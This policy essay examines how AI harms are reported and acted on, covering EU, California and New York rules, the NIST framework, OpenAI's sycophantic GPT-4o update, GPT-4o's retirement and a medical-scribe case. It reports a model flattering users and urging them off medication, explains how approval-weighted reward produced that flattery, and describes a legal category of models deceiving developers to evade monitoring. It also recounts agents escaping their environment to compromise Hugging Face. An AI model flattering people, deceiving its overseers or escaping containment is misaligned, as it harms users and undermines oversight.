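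EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine rights groups, criticises the Commission for relying heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and holding no proper public-interest consultation when it prepared the amendment. The amendment cites "consultations of stakeholders", which is compatible with the criticism because companies are stakeholders too.

EDRi also warns that developers now have a reason to launch before the deadline, because a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly. A chatbot-like product that changes every few weeks may not stay exempt for long, depending on which changes authorities consider significant. A new system prompt, for example, can change how a system treats people without looking like a design change.

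### California's portal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" through a portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

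That term is much narrower than it sounds. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

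A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes cases where a chatbot's bad dietary advice poisons one person or an AI scribe records a wrong dose that kills a patient. An emergency-services agency has good reason to concentrate on disasters, but few members of the public will ever see an incident that qualifies. A developer's own staff are the most likely to discover that a model has deceived the developer.

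The definition can also miss events that the law seems meant to cover. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the definition didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage normally counts only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described above.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the alarm by ordering new safety rules, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The definition of an incident may therefore widen. SB 53's existing annual review won't necessarily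 widen it, because the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

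From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. An incident it reviews in late January 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2028, and a public report it never reviews needn't appear at all. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. This protects the people who file them, but it prevents outsiders from searching the reports for patterns, which they can do with vaccine reports.

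Another part of the law may help more people. Whenever developers release a new frontier model or substantially modify one, they must publish a way for the public to contact them. A user's relative can then write to the developer without an account. The law doesn't require the developer to reply.

### New York from January 2027

Under its RAISE Act, New York will also have a public route, run by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

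The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) nearly match California's, so New York's law excludes the same everyday harms. The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also provide that the office "may" review what the public sends. The office's first annual report is due in January 2028. The law creates no new right to sue over a breach (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*), but an injured person may still be able to sue under other laws.

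The main difference is that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has.

Suppose a developer receives a user's report of a qualifying incident on 1 March, staff first read it on 20 March, and they confirm the incident on 30 March. If the report was detailed enough to support a reasonable belief that the incident occurred, New York's deadline is 23 March. California's deadline is 4 April if reading the report counts as discovering the incident, or 14 April if discovery requires confirmation.

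Neither law clearly covers a developer that leaves its reports unread. Reading a report starts the reporting deadline, so a cynical company has a reason to delay reading it. A developer acting in good faith should count the deadline from the day a serious report arrives. It should also ask the organisations that use its system to pass on incidents immediately, because under the EU's Article 73 the 15-day deadline can run from the day one of them, such as a hospital, learns of the incident.

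### The voluntary US standard

No general US federal law requires AI developers to take complaints from affected people. The closest thing to a national standard is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023.

Two provisions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework concern feedback. Under Govern 5.1, an organisation should have policies for collecting, prioritising and using feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. Under Measure 3.3, it should have processes through which end users and affected communities can "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and should build this feedback into the measures it uses to evaluate the system.

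As written, Measure 3.3 of NIST's framework is more useful to an ordinary person than California's portal. It covers minor harms, includes people who don't use the system, and lets people challenge a result. A rejected job applicant, for example, should be able to ask the company to review the decision, and the company should count successful appeals when it evaluates its hiring tool. But the framework sets no deadlines, and NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows it.

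A customer can make Measure 3.3 binding by writing it into the contract. For example, a hospital's contract for an AI scribe could require the supplier to answer reports of wrong doses within two working days and let the hospital stop paying if the supplier doesn't.

### One case through every route

Suppose the man whose chatbot told him for two weeks that he was a "chosen one" stops taking his medication and spends a week in a psychiatric hospital. His wife has screenshots. The company that runs the chatbot also trained the model, which is large enough to count as a frontier model. The table covers the case as if the couple lived in each place in turn.

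| Route | Can his wife use it? | Does the case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU general complaint | Yes, under her own name | Only if she can identify a breach of the Act |
| EU downstream complaint | No | Not for a relative; only a company building on the model can complain |
| EU whistleblower tool | No | Yes, if an employee suspects a breach |
| EU incident report, high-risk systems | No, the developer files it | Probably not, because a general chatbot isn't normally high-risk |
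| EU incident report, advanced models | No, the developer files it | Possibly |
| California portal | Yes | No |
| New York's route | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| NIST's framework | Only if the company follows it | Yes |

Her best argument in the EU is Article 5. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A week in hospital is significant harm, and the distortion need not be intended.

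It would be harder to show that the chatbot used a purposefully manipulative technique. The developer would say that it had merely learned to be agreeable because users rated agreeable answers highly. His wife could reply that the chatbot exploited a disability, but she would have to show that his illness counted as one and that the chatbot had taken advantage of it. Her case would be much stronger if the company had received similar complaints and left the flattery in place because it kept people talking. The company holds the evidence for that, and the AI Office could demand it.

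If the model is among the most advanced, the company that makes it has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and his stay in hospital could well meet the Act's definition of one. But if the company decides that the chatbot wasn't to blame and reports nothing, his wife can't use the complaints tool to challenge that decision.

The case falls outside every part of California's definition. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it. The chatbot deceived a user, but the law covers only deception of the developer. Even if the same update had put 60 people in hospital, the harm could count as catastrophic only if the state treated 60 separate conversations as a single incident. Encouraging a delusion also isn't one of the three kinds of conduct that count as catastrophic.

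In the United States, she could instead complain to her state's attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator. Both take complaints about almost any product, but the commission doesn't resolve individual cases. Wherever she lives, she should also report the problem to the developer, which can act fastest.

### Databases built from news reports

If a newspaper covers the case, the case may also be added to a public incident database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit. Anyone can suggest an incident, and editors group the published articles about it into one entry. The OECD's incident monitor relies on software to search news articles for AI incidents and hazards.

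These databases accept reports that the regulators exclude, because they have no threshold of 50 deaths and cover every developer. Anyone can search them. A hospital about to buy a chatbot for patients can look up how similar products have failed and test for the same faults. A regulator can check whether a complaint about one company resembles incidents at others.

But an incident generally has to interest a journalist before it gets an entry. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot will get coverage, whereas 300 slightly wrong doses in clinical notes probably won't, even though they may do more harm in total. Famous companies and English-speaking countries also get more attention. As with complaints, more entries don't necessarily mean more harm.

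Entries in incident databases usually lack the exact model version and the full conversation, so a developer often can't reproduce the fault. They also arrive late, because someone has to be harmed and tell a journalist, who then has to publish an article. The databases are therefore good for learning what kinds of harm occur, but poor for estimating how often they occur or for noticing that a recent update was dangerous.

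### Protection from blame in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report such near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. NASA's analysts read the reports and may call the people who sent them to learn more. NASA then removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database, and it sends alerts about hazards.

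A pilot who reports a mistake also gets some protection. If the FAA later finds out about it by other means, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, the breach was unintentional and didn't involve an accident or a crime, and the FAA hadn't found against the pilot in the previous five years.

Without this protection, a pilot who descends too early and gets away with it has good reason to keep quiet, and may be the only person who knows that the chart was confusing. The FAA first ran a similar scheme itself, then concluded that people would report more freely to a body with no power to punish them. NASA has since received more than two million reports. Nobody ran a trial comparing reporting with and without the protection, so its exact effect is unknown, but it seems unlikely that so many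 professionals would have volunteered their mistakes to the agency that licenses them.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a doctor who signs a note containing the wrong dose, written by an AI scribe. To report the error, the doctor has to admit missing it. A hospital could have an outside university receive such reports, remove the names and pass on the patterns. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within ten days. Engineers who notice that they skipped a safety test could use a similar system. The AI Office's whistleblower tool can protect the identities of people who report their employer's wrongdoing, but it doesn't promise leniency to people who report their own mistakes.

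The comparison fails for most users and their families. The man's wife has done nothing wrong, so she doesn't need immunity. If she stays silent, it is more likely because she doesn't know where to write, doubts that anyone will read it, or doesn't want strangers to know about her husband's illness. Confidentiality would help with the last of these.

Pilots are also trained to recognise a near miss, and they share the danger with their passengers. A chatbot's user may believe its bad advice, and the engineer who trained the chatbot is in no danger from that advice. Aircraft also change slowly, so a warning about a confusing landing approach may stay useful for years, while a warning about a chatbot may concern a version that no longer exists.

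Extending the pilots' protection to AI developers would also be a mistake. It works in aviation because it covers an individual's unintentional error, while aircraft accidents, crimes and deliberate violations remain punishable. A developer that released a model despite its own testers' warnings hasn't made that kind of error. If it could get immunity by reporting the harm afterwards, it would have less reason to heed its testers next time.

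## Acting on feedback: fixes, rollbacks and model retirements

Whichever channel a warning comes through, somebody has to decide what to do about it. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Confirm the problem by reproducing it on the version the person used, or by reading a sample of the reports behind an alarm.
2. Rate its severity by asking how bad the harm could be, how many people the fault reaches and whether anyone could undo the harm.
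3. Name one person who decides, and give that person the authority to withdraw a version.
4. Choose a response, such as a fix, a warning, a restriction or a rollback (withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one).
5. Tell the people who reported the problem what happened.
6. Measure whether the problem fell.

If a fault could kill someone, the fourth step should come first. For example, a hospital that suspects its AI scribe is entering one patient's medicines in another patient's record should switch the scribe off before looking for the cause.

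Fixes, rollbacks and model retirements differ in speed and side effects. The examples below come from OpenAI and Canvas Medical, a company whose AI agent updates patients' records.

| Response | Typical speed | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or explanation | Hours | Leaves the fault in place and relies on people reading it | Canvas Medical explains to clinicians how its agent reorganises what they say |
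| Quick patch | Hours | May only reduce the fault | OpenAI changes ChatGPT's hidden instructions, 27 April 2025 |
| Rollback | About a day | Brings back the old version's faults | OpenAI restores an earlier GPT-4o, 28–29 April 2025 |
| Restriction | Days | Also limits people who had no problem | ChatGPT moves sensitive conversations to another model, September 2025 |
| Full fix | Weeks | May cause new faults, so it needs testing | Canvas Medical rewrites its agent's instructions, late 2025 |
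| Retirement | Weeks or months | Users lose the model for good | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 |

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. On 2 May, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

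In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to that account, the April update combined changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

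Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI decided to launch because of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts.

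The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a less favorable account of the same decision. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against the release, but management approved it because users of the new version came back more often. In both accounts, people inside the company noticed the problem before the public did, but the accounts differ on how clearly those people said so. That is a good reason to record testers' objections in writing.

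After the update, users posted examples of the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues point out that some of these users were trying to provoke a bad answer, so the posts were better evidence of what the model could say than of how often it said it. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI lists user feedback as one of several signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the public complaints influenced its decisions.

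Patching first and rolling back second was sensible, and five days from launch to full withdrawal is fast. But OpenAI had warnings in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Those people were using an earlier version. The rollback restored a version from March that also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder, so it undid a sudden worsening but left an older problem in place. If somebody had logged the emails as reports and looked for a pattern, OpenAI might have started work on that problem a month sooner.

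### What OpenAI promised afterwards

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but didn't mention the testers' doubts. The developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and compared the longer account that followed to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The longer account is more useful because it identifies a decision that people could have made differently.

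Between them, the two accounts promised to:

- treat personality, deception and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good;
- test for sycophancy before deployment;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its launch;
- give testers' judgement more weight;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations;
- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback;
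- let users choose between personalities, and explore "democratic feedback" on the defaults.

Outsiders can check the last of these promises. OpenAI has since added a choice of styles and run the public consultation on its model specification. The first promise matters most for safety, but nobody outside the company can see whether a tester's doubts have blocked a launch since.

### How training for approval can harm people

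People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that is bad for them, and training on those ratings teaches the model to write more answers like it. For example, a man who tells a chatbot that he plans to stop his medication may prefer an answer that congratulates him over one that advises him to see his doctor first.

A simple model shows how a new reward signal can change what training favours. Let w be the weight on approval, so that each answer's score is

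(1 − w) × main signal + w × approval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher when w, the weight on approval, is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.4 (0.72 to 0.68). The flattering answer comes out ahead once approval makes up more than a third of the score, even though nobody has changed the main signal or decided that flattery is good. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

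The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, much the same evidence that the new reward signal relied on. If a model has learned to win approval, it will look better on a test that measures approval. Frequent return visits are also hard to interpret, since someone may come back every day because the chatbot is useful or because they have stopped talking to their friends.

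Training only on thumbs-down votes wouldn't solve the problem, because people also vote down unwelcome truths. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction is an improvement, but a user can stay happily dependent on a chatbot for months, and people who were badly hurt may no longer be there to answer. A developer should also ask some users weeks later how the advice turned out, and test separately for flattery, without letting user approval override the result.

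### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. The protest had changed a product decision faster than most formal consultations could have started. The rest of the history went less well for the campaign:

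| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Withdrew it from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended business customers' access through custom chatbots |
| 14 October 2026 | Gave notice that the last versions available to outside developers would close on 14 January 2027 |

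In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that complaints about the first removal had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and more settings for tone. It saw no need to keep GPT-4o because the newer models had these improvements and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Campaigners disputed the percentage. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, they argued that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The point about free users is a good one, because if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The percentage also represents a large number of people, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 500,000.

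The campaign itself was much smaller. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed its main petition, and about thirty had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. Campaigners had first demanded the model's return, but now asked only for a promise not to delete its weights. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not replied.

### What the #keep4o posts asked for

Two studies examined posts on X with the campaign's hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without warning "a huge blow". Another considered the model inseparable from a character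 named Rui, so moving to GPT-5 meant losing him.

Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to argue about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai thinks taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. That is plausible, though somebody who writes that OpenAI "forced" a model on them is already close to talking about rights. About half of the posts with the strongest language made a rights argument, but that figure comes from only 31 posts.

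Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted them into categories. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand:

- 46% wanted accountability, such as an explanation of major changes or a response to users' concerns;
- 42% wanted OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o;
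- 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the switching of sensitive conversations;
- 12% wanted a fairer transition, with reasonable notice or an adequate replacement;
- 1% wanted compensation or another specific remedy.

A post could make several demands. The gap between the top two may mean little, because Wu has so far checked the coding of users' reasons, on 200 posts, but not the coding of their demands. Both studies also cover people committed enough to use the hashtag, who may have little in common with typical GPT-4o users. Even so, knowing that users demanded accountability is useful to a developer, which could meet much of that demand without continuing to run the old model.

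Wu argues that users should have a defined role before a major change, because they know how they use a model, which the developer often doesn't. In August 2025, OpenAI could have learned from a short survey of regular GPT-4o users that many needed time to move their work. The company said afterwards that it had learned this from complaints.

### What a developer owes people who want a risky model

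According to 量子位, families who blame GPT-4o for serious harm began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that the model emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. Other users say the model relieved their anxiety, and some autistic people used it to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

The decision to keep such a model should depend on how serious and common the harm is, and on whether a narrower restriction would prevent most of it. OpenAI has published no estimate of either for GPT-4o. Users' preferences can't settle the decision, because the people the model harms may be among those who like it most. A developer also can't settle it by dismissing its critics as addicts, because many of the posts in Lai's study were about work, and someone attached to a chatbot may still be right that the replacement is worse.

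A company can easily be honest about why it is retiring a model. Fifteen days was a long time to leave GPT-4o running if OpenAI thought it was too dangerous to keep, but short notice if the reason was that few people used it. The announcement gave usage and better replacements as the reasons, not danger, although OpenAI had said in August 2025 that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The archived notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave software developers 91 days before the company removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version that tracked the model in ChatGPT. People who confided in the model every night had at least as strong a claim to three months' notice as developers with code to update.

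Switching sensitive conversations to another model was reasonable in principle because it restricted only the riskiest use. OpenAI had announced it on 2 September, but many users seem to have discovered it only when the answers changed. A message at the moment of the switch would have told them which model was answering and why.

Lai recommends "end-of-life" pathways such as archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Archives are harmless and useful. Optional access suits a model whose risks are mild and well understood, but not one that might encourage a user to stop taking medication. Carrying the relationship over could also preserve the user's dependence. OpenAI did something like this when it made its newer models warmer. A developer that makes a model warmer should test it for sycophancy as carefully as if users had never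 asked for the change.

Campaigners also want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that anyone can run it. A coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group argues that this would be safe because OpenAI rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomy in 2024. Those ratings don't cover emotional manipulation, the subject of the lawsuits, and OpenAI couldn't patch or withdraw a model that thousands of people had downloaded. Its obligations to existing users don't extend to publishing the weights. Asking OpenAI to keep them privately is a much smaller request. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights would also let investigators test an old model when somebody reports a harm late.

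### One complaint about a medical record

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) follows complaints through to engineering changes. It covers Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical agent that listens to an appointment and enters diagnoses, prescriptions and notes in the patient's electronic record. Clinicians at practices using Canvas's records system could comment during or after an appointment, and left 107 comments between September and December 2025.

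One clinician praised a note but said that the agent had "misattributed her discussion of her dad's psychiatric issues as her issues". An error like that can follow a patient for years. The complaint went through these stages:

1. The team read the agent's logs. Hyperscribe first turns speech into a transcript, then the transcript into instructions, and then the instructions into entries in the record, and it can store the output of each stage.
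2. They traced the fault to the second stage, where the prompt was vague about who was speaking.
3. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to speech software that was better at telling voices apart.
4. Under the team's procedure, each new version of the agent had to go through a test on 823 cases before release.
5. Comments about misattribution, of which there were eight in all, fell to two.

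The team made the fix quickly because the logs let them repair one stage without rebuilding the rest. They made two changes, though, so it's unclear which helped more. The fix may also have been incomplete, since clinicians who reviewed notes for the test set found many cases where the agent had recorded a doctor's personal anecdote as the patient's history.

The team sorted its investigations into six outcomes: a fix, a question back to the clinician, an explanation that the system was working as intended, a feature request, a customised setting, or a longer investigation. Their example of a longer investigation was data from one patient contaminating another's record, and the cause was still unclear. A fault that serious calls for a restriction while the investigation continues, but Shah and colleagues don't say whether the team imposed one. A company can use the "working as intended" outcome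 to close a complaint about a bad design, so an outsider should read a sample of those cases first.

### Why a falling share of complaints doesn't prove fewer errors

In September, 78.6% of the comments on Hyperscribe reported errors. By December the figure was 30.0%, while positive comments had risen from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process works. It is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of comments in each month, and without it the percentages are compatible with more error reports in December than in September:

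| | Error reports | All comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 11 | 14 | 78.6% |
| December, if errors fell | 6 | 20 | 30.0% |
| December, if errors rose | 12 | 40 | 30.0% |

These counts are hypothetical, but all fit the published percentages and the total of 107. In the last row, clinicians reported slightly more errors, and the share of errors fell only because they also sent many more compliments and requests.

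Error reports could also fall for reasons other than improvements to the agent. Clinicians may have tired of reporting the same fault, learned to correct it themselves, or come to trust the agent and checked its notes less carefully. The least satisfied practices may have stopped using it. The number of reports also has to be compared with the number of appointments, since six errors in 100 notes is a higher rate than 11 in 1,000. The comments came from early adopters, whom the researchers describe as possibly more engaged than most. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed several of its authors.

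The 823-case test offers some independent evidence. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for each case, and a language model used them to grade the agent's notes. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and to the structure of the agent's output, all scored between 83% and 84%. The score jumped with the fifth version, when the team adopted newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better models probably contributed more to the gain than their own engineering did.

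The earlier fixes may have worked even though the scores stayed flat. A median can stay the same when a rare fault is repaired, and the test couldn't detect some of the problems clinicians reported, such as a recording that they couldn't stop while it was paused. To find out whether misattribution had fallen, the team could have had clinicians check 200 random notes from before the fix and 200 from after it against the recordings, and counted the mistakes. Running all 823 cases cost about $3,600 for each version, and clinicians spent 919 hours on the test, mostly writing the criteria beforehand, so a smaller check aimed at one fault should be practical.

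### Records an outsider could inspect

A developer that says it listens to feedback should be able to show a log connecting each serious warning to a decision. The table is such a log for the two best-documented cases above, based only on what the companies have published.

| Entry in the log | ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Hyperscribe's misattribution fault |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Testers' doubts before launch, undated | Clinician's comment, undated |
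| How staff confirmed it | Two days of monitoring | Traced it to one prompt |
| Severity rating | None published | "Clinically significant", with no scale |
| Who decided | Not named | Not named |
| Action and date | Patch on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | New prompt and speech software, no exact date |
| What reporters heard | Two public accounts | Not stated |
| Measurement before and after | None published | Comments fell to two, with no error rate |

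These are two of the more open companies, but neither log shows who had the authority to act or includes error rates measured before and after the change. A log should also include warnings that led to no action, with the reason, because a list of successful fixes can't show what the company ignored. The public version can omit patients' names and security details, provided an auditor can see the full one.

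An auditor could then test the log in both directions. She would pick 20 serious reports at random and check what happened to each. She would also take 20 changes that the company attributes to feedback, look for the reports that prompted them, and check that those reports came before the decision. Only the second check would reveal that a company had credited users with a change it had scheduled months earlier.

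Outsiders can already do some of this with public documents. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with the company's observed actions. OpenAI's list of model retirements for developers is easier to check because it includes the dates of each notice and shutdown alongside the company's rules. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the last two GPT-4o versions, and the list doesn't include a reason for the difference.

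## Deciding when to wait for input and when to release

A developer with a new version ready can release it now and fix what people complain about, or wait until the people it might affect have had a say. Waiting for a panel to meet leaves people exposed to any dangerous error the update would correct, but releasing it now can introduce a new one that harms people until somebody notices.

No developer could consult the public on every release. In early 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday model or its instructions four times in eight weeks. At that rate, it would make about 13 changes during a six-month citizens' assembly. Larger launches also come close together. On 11 September, when GPT-6 Astra was already out, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described rapid rollouts across the industry. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers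 GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were also improving about twice as fast as before.

### What delay costs

When a release waits for input, users go without whatever the new version does better, so it helps to ask what those improvements are. If an update stops an AI scribe from confusing two medicines, a month's delay means another month of wrong prescriptions, but patients lose nothing if the update only adds a choice of fonts. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. OpenAI sells the product, though, and the benefits of AI in general don't show what people lose if one update arrives a month late.

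Delaying a model's release can also leave security flaws unfixed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. OpenAI's *AI policy window* cites Greg Brockman, the company's president, on a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders. These are good reasons to give security teams a model early, but they don't require releasing it to everyone at the same time.

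Waiting can also put a developer behind its competitors. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Most of that loss falls on the company, and Sam Altman has said that shifting focus towards safety would be worth it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). The loss affects the public only if users move to a less careful rival. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of releasing a model's weights, accounts for how easily an attacker can find a substitute. Holding a model back for three months protects people for only a week if an equally capable one is available elsewhere by then.

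### What haste costs

OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 despite testers' doubts. Harm can also start before a release. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the escaped model was unreleased and that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training afterwards. Users had no access to the model, so they could not have warned OpenAI about it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

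Skipping consultation doesn't always save time. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human-rights institute IHRB, argues that other industries learned, often late, that leaving out affected communities leads to conflict and delay. The article gives no figures, but its argument fits what happened in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and had to bring it back within days.

### Sorting decisions by the harm they could do

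In most cases, developers can decide whether to wait for input by asking whether anyone could undo the harm and whether the people harmed would notice it. The first question has to be about the harm, not the release, because a developer can withdraw almost any hosted version within a day or so, but that doesn't restore deleted files or cure a user who has been poisoned.

| | People would notice | People probably wouldn't notice |
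|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo it** | A chatbot becomes curt. Release it and listen. | A bank's software overcharges some borrowers. Release it only with regular checks of random loans. |
| **Nobody can undo it** | An AI agent deletes users' files. Test it first, then release it to a few people with a quick way to switch it off. | A chatbot helps someone plan an attack. Agree the rules before release. |

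Complaints work well for the curt chatbot because thousands of people encounter the fault on the first morning, many of them report it, and nobody is much worse off once the developer restores the old tone.

The overcharged borrowers have nothing to report, so the bank can't learn anything from a lack of complaints and has to check the loans itself. If the software overcharges one borrower in 100, checking 300 random loans gives the bank a 95% chance of finding at least one overcharge. If it overcharges one in 100,000, the bank would need to check 300,000 loans for the same chance.

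Neither method works for rare catastrophes. Suppose one conversation in ten billion gives somebody decisive help with an attack. A trial of 30 million conversations would have a 0.3% chance of including one, so the model would almost certainly pass. If the model then had 100 million conversations a day after release, such a conversation would occur about once every 100 days, and people might not learn of it until the attack.

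### Input that has to come first

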